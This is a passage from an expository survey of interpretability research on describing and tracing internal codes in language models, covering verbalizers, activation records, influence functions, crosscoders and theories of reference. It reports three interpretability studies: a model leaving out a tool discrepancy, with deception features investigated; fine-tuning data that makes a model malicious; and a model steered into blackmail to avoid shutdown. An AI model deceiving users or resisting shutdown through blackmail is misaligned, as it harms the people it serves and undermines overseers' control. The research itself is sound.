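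After the first 100 training steps, the reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems. Information useful to an auditor may contribute little to the vector, so training can replace it with information that contributes more.

This supports the main argument of Šekrst and Geld. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify a vector, but not that it correctly explains what the vector does, just as a house number identifies a house without describing it. Before counting a description as an explanation, they want a separate check, such as swapping "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas prompt.

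### Describing a feature without a text

Text inversion is less of a concern when the code did not come from any particular text, as with a dictionary feature. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe features from their directions alone. Their system adds a feature's direction to the activity of a Gemma 3 model while it reads a fixed prompt. The layers after that point learn to produce the feature's label, which comes from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features and automatic descriptions. SAEExplainer, which proposed the label about film titles containing "Hates", works similarly.

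The best version was trained on 48,000 features. A judge compared its descriptions of other features with their Neuronpedia labels and found that they matched for 52% of features that met the same quality standard as the training examples, and for 81% of a smaller group that the dictionary's own training had prioritised. Without this training, the model's descriptions matched only 1 to 3% of the labels. As few as 1,500 training examples raised the match rate to between 36 and 74%. The verbalizer also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer, where 57 to 66% of its descriptions matched. It must have learned to read something from the vectors, because guesses that ignored them would be unlikely to match so many labels.

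When Meng and colleagues added two directions together, the descriptions could combine their meanings. For example, a feature for river names and one for overflowing gave "river overflow". Reversing a direction sometimes produced a related meaning, such as "lesson plan" from "lessons learned", but did not produce the opposite one. Results were worse in smaller models and usually worse in later layers, perhaps because fewer layers remained to turn the direction into words.

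The verbalizer is never given exemplars, but its training labels were based on them and may contain errors that come from them, so agreement with those labels is an uncertain measure of whether a description is correct. To show how the verbalizer's descriptions could differ from Neuronpedia's labels, Meng and colleagues picked a feature that was consistently most active on the word "forever". The verbalizer wrote "forever", while Neuronpedia's label described lasting, enduring and eternal states. A judge that treats the Neuronpedia label as the standard might mark the verbalizer's more precise description as wrong.

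## Tracing a code to its earlier occurrences

A code's past can give clues to its meaning in four ways. The network may have computed the same code earlier in the text it is processing. A record of its activity on other texts may show similar states. Particular training examples may have led the network to form the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, may show when the code formed.

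### Earlier in the same text

A transformer keeps what it has computed at each position, and attention heads at later positions can retrieve it. A head turns the activation vector at the current position into a query, q. It turns the vector at each earlier position j into a key, k_j, and a value, v_j, which is what the head would copy from there. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position:

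s_j = q·k_j / √n

w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

retrieved vector = w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + …

Here n is the number of entries in a key. Suppose only two earlier positions matter. One stores a code for numbers ending in 91 and the other a code for numbers ending in 92, both with a strength of 4. If the match scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the head retrieves the first code with a strength of 2.9 and the second with a strength of 1.1. To trace a retrieved code to its source, an interpreter multiplies each position's weight by the strength of the code in that position's value and sees which positions contributed most.

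Claude Opus 4.6 had to choose between two such numbers when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool that they had rigged to return 492. Its instructions said that the user could not see the tool's output but that the model should report results accurately. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, an initial analysis found features for bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive the user. An attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 91" was active at that point. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. When the model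 wrote its answer, it attended to both places, but more strongly to its own earlier result.

The deception features became active only after the model had given its answer, too late to influence it. An activation oracle applied just after "491" also described the answer as deceptive. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "are you sure?" Anthropic concludes that the model reported the number it had computed earlier and then recognised that the report was misleading. Someone who examined only the activity after the answer could easily have concluded that the model planned to deceive.

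The graph shows that the model drew more on its earlier answer, but not why. Removing the code for "ends in 91" from the positions in the question would further test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should then report 492.

### Earlier in a record of activity

Attention reaches back only to the start of the current text. To find out when a network was in a similar state before that, an experimenter has to store its activation vectors along with the passages that produced them. The experimenter can then search this record with a whole activation vector before deciding which codes the vector contains, whereas collecting exemplars from past activity requires choosing a code first.

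In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built a record of this kind for the language model Gemma 2 9B. They ran about 3,900 documents through the model and stored 26 million vectors from one layer, each with the text around its token. Their system, HARP, gives an AI agent a vector to interpret and lets it search the record for similar ones. The agent can read the text stored with the vectors it finds, but not the text that produced the vector it is interpreting.

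The search ranks stored vectors by their dot product with the vector in question. This works badly if all the vectors share a large component. Suppose every vector in the toy network has 10 in its fourth unit. A bridge is then (3, 3, 0, 10) and a dog is (3, 0, 3, 10). They look almost identical because the cosine between them is 0.92, whereas it is 0.5 without the shared component. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore subtract the average vector before storing anything. When they search, they also ignore the directions in which the vectors vary most, because these mostly reflect generic differences, and they can leave out punctuation and words such as "the".

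One vector usually contains several codes, which the agent finds one at a time. It looks for a theme in the retrieved passages, averages the vectors that fit the theme to get a direction u, and removes that direction from the original vector a:

a′ = a − (u·a)·u

When the toy network represents a bridge and a dog together, its activity is (6, 3, 3, 0). If the agent notices the bridges first and removes the bridge code, the remaining activity is (1.5, −1.5, 3, 0). This has a bridge reading of zero and a cosine of 0.87 with the dog code, so a second search should return passages about dogs. But because the two codes overlap, the removal also halves the dog reading, from 6.36 to 3.18. A weaker code might have disappeared.

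Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that sparse autoencoders and activation oracles are like compressed, imperfect copies of such a record, and that they may not yet reveal much that a search of the original would miss. The best evidence is the Taboo task, which they ran on 20 models, each with its own secret word. A single search of the record found the word, or one closely related to it, 73% of the time, compared with 80% for an activation oracle and 51% for a method based on sparse autoencoder features. The argument applies less well to their test of detecting a given concept, because HARP beat both alternatives there by writing pairs of contrasting sentences and taking the difference of their means, not by searching the record.

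#### What a record costs to store

The size of a record is easy to calculate:

bytes = tokens × numbers per vector × layers × bytes per number

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a text of 1,500 tokens, only a few pages, in a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. Storing one vector per token per layer, at two bytes per number, takes 1.97 gigabytes. Researchers who work with a large corpus therefore usually store vectors from only one layer or a few. Even then, the vectors for 1.28 billion tokens in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) took up about 10.5 terabytes, or roughly 8 kilobytes per token.

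*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, makes files up to 3.6 times smaller by rounding each number to one byte and then compressing the result. Another option is to store only the active dictionary features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) did this for 24 million tokens and needed about 12 gigabytes per layer, whereas full vectors at 8 kilobytes per token would need about 200 gigabytes. But such a record omits everything the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

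A smaller sample is often enough for training a dictionary. In every setting that *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* tested, an eighth of the vectors or fewer gave results about as good as the full set. A search for earlier occurrences of a rare code can't rely on a smaller sample, because the only relevant occurrence may be among the vectors left out. HARP had this problem with summaries of US Congress bills. Its record contained few legal documents, so even the nearest vectors did not reflect what the bills were about. Adding a small set of other legal documents solved the problem without retraining.

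#### When neighbours mislead

Two vectors can be close and still mean different things. In the toy network, (6, 0, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with both the bridge code and the dog code, so a search would return both subjects even if the activity represented neither. The retrieved passages may also share something besides the code of interest, just as photographs of surfing all contain water. HARP's agent can check for this by writing new sentences that resemble the passages but lack the supposed concept, then seeing whether their vectors are still similar.

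Such lookalikes affect some methods more than others. In the concept-detection test, the activation oracle ranked a text with the concept above one without it 88% of the time. This fell to 76% when the texts without the concept were on closely related topics, such as code that handles data but never mentions the format in question. HARP's score fell only from 89% to 86%.

HARP uses only averages, differences and projections, so it can't find a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way. Each question also takes many searches and calls to a language model. A record is valid only while the network's weights stay the same, because after further training the same pattern may stand for something else, and the old vectors can no longer be compared with new ones.

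### In the training data

A network has its codes because of the data it was trained on. The most direct way to find out whether a training example contributed to a code is to train the network again without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually impractical, since each example would require its own training run. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

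influence of z = −∇φᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the network's loss on the training example z, and φ is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the strength of a code on a certain text. ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each of the network's weights changes. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Where the curvature is high, a single example can't move the weights far, because that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

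A network with two weights shows what the Hessian does. Suppose a small increase in either weight strengthens the code by the same amount, so ∇φ = (1, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

| Example | ∇L(z) | Influence | Influence if curvature is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, −1) | 2/4 + 1/1 = 1.5 | 3 |
| B | (−3, 0) | 3/4 + 0 = 0.75 | 3 |

Both examples push the weights in a direction that strengthens the code, but B pushes only on the weight that is hard to move, so its influence is half as large.

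For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries. Researchers approximate it one layer at a time, or ignore the curvature, in which case A and B would seem equally important. They also need a gradient for every training example. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes an established shortcut called TRAK, which uses a fixed random matrix to turn each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. Dot products between the short lists roughly match those between the full gradients, so researchers can store the short lists and reuse them for every new question.

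Text-matching tools don't use gradients. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, takes text written by one of the institute's OLMo models and finds long word-for-word matches in the training data. Such tools can keep an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it. They can then find a phrase among a trillion positions in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the index left to search. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase there, but it may have learned the same thing from paraphrases that the search can't find. OLMoTrace also starts from text, so anyone tracing a code has to search for passages that activate it.

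#### From a code to its training examples

Most influence functions explain a particular output, and the training examples they rank highest often resemble that output in wording but not in meaning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, cite earlier research in which a simple keyword search was as good as influence functions, or better, at finding the training text behind a fact. They therefore apply the formula to a code:

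φ = v·a(x)

where v is a direction, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature, and a(x) is the activation vector on a text x. The result estimates how much each training example strengthened the code itself, whatever words the model used.

They also derive two cheaper approximations. The first compares the answer in the training data with the answer that the model would have given to the same prompt before training on it:

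projection difference = v·a(training answer) − v·a(model's own answer)

The second, called a vector filter, uses only v·a(training answer). If the training answer has a reading of 5 and the model's own answer has a reading of 1, the projection difference is 4, so training on this example should strengthen the code. If the model's own answer already has a reading of 5, the difference is 0 and training on the example should change the code little, but the vector filter still ranks it highly. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, about as long as ordinary influence functions. The projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

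Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on data that makes a model behave badly. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad medical advice can make it malicious on unrelated subjects as well. They used four such datasets, in which half of the examples were harmless, and ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil". When they removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, its answers were much less evil. The full method worked best on all four datasets, and the approximations often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. The retraining is good evidence that the rankings pick out examples that contribute to the behaviour, but fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with the text from which a model first learns most of its codes.

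Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied that earlier stage, called pretraining. They measured each training sample's influence on how well one part of the network does its job, counting only that part's weights. Most of their experiments concern induction heads, the attention heads that complete a repeated phrase such as "Aunt Sally". In four small models of the Pythia family, they ranked all the samples from the period when these heads form by influence. Removing the gradients of the top samples, at most a tenth of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and repeating those samples sped it up. Doing the same with an equal number of random samples had hardly any effect.

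The heads continue repeated sequences of any kind. The most influential samples included XML, LaTeX, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg" many times. Because markup is full of repetition, someone who labelled the heads from these samples might have mistaken them for markup detectors.

The heads also did not depend on any small set of samples. In the models that had missed the most influential samples, they eventually became about as strong as in the others. They developed noticeably even when Chen and colleagues masked the gradients of 95% of the samples, chosen at random. Influential samples from other stages of training worked as well as those from the period when the heads formed. When a mechanism is useful on so much text, the best way to identify the examples that produced it may be to describe what they have in common. A code for a rare fact might come from far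 fewer examples.

Chen and colleagues' results for sparse autoencoder features are preliminary, and their method ignores any influence a training example has through earlier parts of the network. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) builds on their approach but traces the training examples behind an explicit symbolic model of the network's behaviour, rather than those behind one unit.

#### Replies in the wrong language

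If a code's activity suggests what kind of training example might have produced it, researchers can also search for such examples. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian.

Anthropic found that a feature for Russia, which makes words such as "Moscow" more likely, was active on the word "next", well before "vodka", the word that would most obviously explain the Russian reply. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply long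 before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

The model seemed to treat slight cues in the English as signs that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that it might have learned this from training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Faint traces of translation in those prompts would then predict a reply in another language. They later found training examples like this.

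The interpretation of the activity had predicted a specific and unusual fault in the data, so finding that fault is good evidence for the interpretation. It is weaker evidence that the fault caused the switching, because only retraining the model without the faulty examples would show how much of the switching they caused.

### During training

Checkpoints can show when a code formed and how it changed afterwards, but training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint makes the code hard to follow. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that autoencoders trained from different random starts learn partly different features, so we can't be sure which feature in the next autoencoder, if any, corresponds to feature 500 in this one.

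A crosscoder avoids this by using one dictionary for all the checkpoints. It reads the activation vectors x_1, x_2, … that the different checkpoints produce on the same token, and computes a single strength for each feature:

f_i = ReLU(e_i1·x_1 + e_i2·x_2 + … + c_i)

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's vector from the same strengths, but with a separate set of directions for each checkpoint t:

x̂_t = b_t + f_1·d_1t + f_2·d_2t + …

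The sparsity term is now the sum of f_i·|d_it| over all features and checkpoints. If checkpoint t doesn't have feature i, this term shrinks the feature's direction vector d_it to nearly zero, so the length of d_it shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

For example, suppose the toy network's activity on a sentence about a bridge is (0, 0, 0, 0) at an early checkpoint, (0, 0, 0, 2) at a middle one and (3, 3, 0, 0) at the end. With a feature strength of 1, the crosscoder's three directions for "bridge" are these same vectors, with lengths of 0, 2 and 4.24. The feature grows at each checkpoint and turns by 90 degrees between the last two. Someone who applied the final bridge code to the middle checkpoint would read zero and wrongly conclude that the network had not yet learned about bridges.

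#### When features form

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features were present from the start, when the weights were still random. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and reached full strength at many different times. Once formed, most remained for over 60% of the checkpoints.

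The loss fell quickly before step 1,000, although few of the later features existed yet. The model was mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and its loss came close to the lowest possible from those statistics alone.

Simple features tended to come first. Those that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that respond to repeated sequences or depend on the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is only a loose tendency. When a language model rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with when each feature was strongest. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also found that features for particular subjects appear only after a certain amount of training and above a certain model size.

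Around step 1,000, most features also changed direction sharply, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. They kept turning afterwards, but slowly enough that their final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. Activity recorded before the sharp turn would therefore be almost useless for interpreting the finished model.

Ge and colleagues checked that the length of a feature's direction is a fair measure of its presence. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to predict when each feature was active. Longer directions went with fewer probe errors, with an average correlation of −0.87. However, the memory and computation the method needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes using crosscoders in the same way to study models that learn one task after another, where old features may change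 or disappear.

#### Dating a code by what the model writes

A simpler way to date a code would be to see when the model starts producing the words that the code promotes. He and colleagues show why this can give the wrong date. A word's score is the dot product of the final activation vector h and the word's row w in the unembedding, and both change during training:

change in score = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

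The score can therefore rise because the model has learned something new (Δh) or because the unembedding has changed to use information the vector already contained (Δw). At training step 1,000, a Pythia model with a billion weights continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When He and colleagues combined the same activation vector with the unembedding from the end of training, the preferred word was "are". Linear probes could also distinguish singular from plural subjects earlier in training than the model's output did.

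In the Pythia models, the unembedding reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. The turn that Ge and colleagues saw at around step 1,000 falls within this period, which is an especially bad time to judge a code by the model's output. Small models that He and colleagues trained differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. The faster it learned, the sooner the output caught up with what the activation vectors contained.

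#### Codes that drift

Even an accurate history can suggest the wrong meaning, because what a network uses for a task at first may not be what it uses later. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed the features that help a Pythia model choose between singular and plural verbs. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, its accuracy on this task rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90%. For each feature, they estimated the effect E of removing it at three later checkpoints and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

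share at checkpoint t = |E_t| / (|E_1| + |E_2| + |E_3|)

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The early model relied partly on word endings, and broader grammatical categories became important later. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages likewise gave way to features that worked across several. But a feature's influence can also recover, as when the feature for "woman" lost most of its influence and then regained some. The shares show only when a feature mattered most, not how much it mattered compared with other features.

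A crosscoder computes one strength for all the checkpoints, which is appropriate only if the same inputs activate a feature throughout training. If the inputs change, it will tend to show one feature fading and another growing, even if the network has gradually adapted a single unit. The neuron that Cammarata followed from "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself" might appear as three separate features. To see that they come from one neuron, a researcher would have to follow that neuron from one checkpoint to the next.

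## When the clues conflict or no human word fits

Exemplars and promoted words sometimes suggest different meanings for the same code, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found when they compared methods of describing features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the mismatch by giving each sparse autoencoder feature two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that direct projection ranks highest for the feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they push the feature hard while the model reads "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest:

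P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the push − P without it

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the push makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. If the highest-ranked token on the list has a probability of 0.00001, the score is almost zero.

One early-layer feature was most active on "primary" and scored 0.82 for input and almost zero for output. A moderate push had no clear effect on how the model continued "She saw a", and a very strong one made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late-layer feature had forms of "hair" at the top of its list and scored 0 for input and 0.81 for output. Pushing it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

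Arad and colleagues call these input features and output features. They tested 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low. Very few features scored high on both.

The clues can agree even when the input score is low. A feature might be active on "her long brown" and promote "hair". Its input score would be zero because none of the activating words is on its list, yet "hair comes next" describes both its activity and its effect. The clues for the "primary" feature also agree if later layers use it to predict what follows "primary".

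The distinction matters to anyone choosing features for steering. In an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average steering score on the AxBench benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but they compare their results with lower scores published by the benchmark's creators. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

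### Two features for green

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) of Anthropic found two features that the usual descriptions can't tell apart. Both are active on the word "green", have exemplars about the colour in computer code, and promote words for green. Both were also active when the model had to name the colour of grass. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A changed nothing.

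Goel and colleagues then looked at the later features that each one connects to, using weights adjusted for how often two features are active together. Feature A connected to features for hex codes, which specify colours in software. Feature B connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green". These connections suggest that feature A should matter when the model has to give green as a hex code. When they asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The description "green as a hex code" therefore fits both feature A's exemplars and its effects.

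They repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a certain prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. In the table, 0 means Claude Opus 4.7 always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
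|---|---|
| Exemplars | 0.457 |
| Exemplars and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Exemplars and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With exemplars alone, Opus did little better than guessing, and the promoted words hardly helped. The later features helped more, but the ranking was still far from perfect. Goel and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample.

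They also examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally refuses to blackmail anyone in a test where it could do so to avoid being shut down. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Adding the feature linked to acting on desperation to the model's activity made the model commit blackmail, and adding the others had no effect.

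### What makes a code refer to something

Sometimes no single description fits all the clues. The right description then depends on what makes a code refer to one thing and not another, and a different kind of clue is decisive under each of the main philosophical theories of reference.

The simplest theory is that a code refers to whatever reliably causes it. In Fred Dretske's 1981 version, as *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains, a signal carries information about a property only if a law guarantees that the property is present whenever the signal is. An interpreter who accepts this should rely on the inputs that activate a code. But a code can have too many causes to choose from. *How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000) points out that a dog, the light that reaches the eye and the dog's ancestors all cause the brain's "dog" state. In a language model, the word "dog" activates the code,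 so the code might refer only to the word. It is harder to explain the Golden Gate Bridge code as referring only to a word, because it is active for many languages and for photographs. Other cases have too few causes. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives the example of Santa Claus, whom people can think about although he has never caused anything.

Dretske's theory also left no room for error, since a signal that guarantees a property can't be wrong about it. He later added learning to the theory. As the philosopher Stephen Stich describes it, an internal state may indicate something before it influences behaviour. If conditioning then connects the state to a movement because of what the state indicates, indicating that thing becomes the state's function. The state can fail to perform this function, so error is possible, and the history of learning becomes the decisive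 clue to what the state means.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007) quotes her example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. The magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field, and the bacteria follow them away from surface water, where the oxygen is toxic to them. The magnetic field causes the alignment, but the swimming system benefits only if the direction leads to oxygen-free water. On Millikan's theory, the magnetosome therefore represents the direction of oxygen-free water. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same reasoning to monkeys' calls, whose meaning depends on the behaviour of the monkeys that respond.

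In a network, the later layers are the consumers and training does the selecting, so the decisive clues would be a code's effects and the reason training preserved those effects. Even then, the code's function can be hard to determine. If training kept a code because it helped predict the word "bark", its function might be to indicate dogs, to indicate that "bark" comes next, or both. According to *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, Millikan later counted the magnetosome among representations that both describe the world and direct action.

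Some other theories identify a state's meaning with its role among other states. Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) is a classic defence of this approach. On this view, a code in the Dallas prompt means "Texas" because it takes the model from a city to the capital of that city's state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that a pattern of activity gets its content from the step it carries out in a simpler description of the computation. But this assumes that we already know what the inputs and outputs mean. If we don't, the same network of roles might fit more than one set of meanings.

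Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, developed a theory specifically for populations of neurons. He separates what a code is about (its referent) from the properties that it ascribes to that thing (its content). The referent is the set of causes outside the nervous system on which the activity depends most, measured across all conditions. He measures dependence by mutual information:

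I = H(code) − H(code | cause)

For a code that is either on or off, H(code) is our uncertainty, in bits, about whether it is on, and H(code | cause) is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the cause is present. The content then depends on the decoder that best reconstructs the referent's properties from the activity. If both an object's position and the square of its position can be decoded, Eliasmith takes the code to represent position, because the sciences use that quantity and every other decoding can be calculated from it. Inputs are decisive on this theory, but a researcher has to sample them far more widely than a list of exemplars does.

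### A dog, or a fox at dusk

Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 pictures, of which 100 contain dogs, 10 contain foxes at dusk and 10 contain foxes in daylight. One code is active for every dog and every fox at dusk, but for nothing else. The code might mean "dog", in which case it is wrong about the 10 foxes at dusk, or it might mean "dog or fox at dusk", in which case it is right about all 1,000 pictures.

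| Description | Activations that fit it | Matching pictures that activate the code | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 91% | 100% | 0.42 bits |
| Dog or fox | 100% | 92% | 0.45 bits |
| Dog or fox at dusk | 100% | 100% | 0.50 bits |

The longest description scores best on every measure, as it always will if the researcher can add each exception to it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for an "or" statement. *Covariance II* explains that the problem arises for any theory on which a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Some things that are not cats also cause the symbol for cats, so on such a theory every mistake becomes part of the symbol's meaning.

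Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory, is that foxes activate the code only because dogs do. If dogs stopped activating it, foxes would too, but dogs would still activate it if foxes stopped, so the code means "dog".

On Millikan's theory, what the code means depends on why training kept it. If it helped the network only with dogs, its responses to foxes are errors. If it also helped with foxes, perhaps because many pictures showed animals that chase hens at night, the longer description may be right. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, identify circumstances in which natural selection would produce a belief about X rather than one about "X or Y".

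A role theorist would look at what the later layers do. If those layers predict a leash and barking when the picture shows a fox, the network is treating the fox as a dog. But the disjunction problem can return for the whole network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* concludes that a network that almost carries out a computation is, strictly speaking, carrying out a slightly different one. Someone could therefore say that the network is correctly computing something odd rather than making a mistake.

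For Eliasmith, the error is the difference between what the code depends on most at this moment, a fox, and what it depends on most across all conditions, dogs. He rules out "dog or fox at dusk" because dusk is one of the conditions, so nobody could measure that dependence across all conditions. This leaves "dog or fox", which also scores higher than "dog" in the table. Eliasmith would answer that foxes are more strongly linked to a separate fox code, but the network in this example might not have one.

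Experiments can help to decide between the readings. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), Pohl, Walker and colleagues discuss a brain response that seems to represent how ripe an apple is. If red apples are usually ripe and green ones are not, the response might only track colour. The experimenter can change ripeness and colour independently by using a variety that can be ripe while green. With the foxes, turning up the light would not help, because on both readings the code should be inactive for a fox in daylight. The experimenter has to change something else, such as how much information the network has about the animal.

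| Experiment | Result if the code means "dog" | Result if it means "dog or fox at dusk" |
|---|---|---|
| Add a caption that identifies the fox, without changing the picture | The code weakens | The code stays active |
| Steer with the code and observe the later layers | They expect things that are true only of dogs | They expect things that are true of both animals |
| Alter the network so that dogs no longer activate the code | Foxes stop activating it too | Foxes may still activate it |
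| Retrain the network without foxes at dusk | The code still forms and still responds to them | The code no longer responds to them |

The second experiment matters most to role theories and to Millikan's, the third to Fodor's, and the last to any theory based on learning. The caption experiment widens the range of conditions, as Eliasmith requires, but a code for anything that looks like a dog would also stay active. If all four experiments favour "dog", all the theories support that label and an interpreter can use it. If the experiments disagree, the best label depends on what it is for. "Dog or fox at dusk" predicts when the code will be active, while "dog" may better predict what the network will do next. Philosophers have not settled the general problem. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a group who consider it unsolved, although its author thinks Dretske, Millikan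 and Fodor made important progress.

### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" would behave like Davidson but would have no evolutionary history and would never have learned anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses this example to argue against theories that make history essential to meaning. On such theories, Swampman's brain states would mean nothing, even though they work exactly as Davidson's do.

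If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as a trained language model, the two models would have the same exemplars, promoted words and attribution graphs, and would respond identically to steering. A label such as "bridge" that correctly predicts what a code does in one model would do so equally well in the other. An interpreter who wants to predict behaviour therefore doesn't need to treat a code's history as part of its meaning, though that history can be good evidence of what the code does.

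Defenders of historical theories can accept that the random model behaves the same way and still deny that its codes represent anything. They can also weaken the historical requirement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of earlier theories. Shea allows functions to come from learning too, so Swampman could acquire meaningful states by interacting with the world.

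Something slightly like Swampman occurs in practice. Ge and colleagues found features in Pythia models whose weights were still random. A purely causal theory could give those features a meaning, but a theory based on learning could not, because the models had not been trained. Historical theories are also hard to apply to a code whose role changes during training, because it isn't obvious which part of its history should count.

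### Chess concepts without names

A code may have consistent causes and effects and still match no existing word. Researchers have looked for such codes in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the program's activity, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people might not already have.

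Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered, and looked for a sparse direction v that satisfied

v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻

at every step t, where z_t⁺ is the activation vector in the preferred continuation and z_t⁻ is the one in a worse continuation. Such a direction might represent the reason for the choice, such as making the pieces more active. They reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero was trying to avoid. To concentrate on advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

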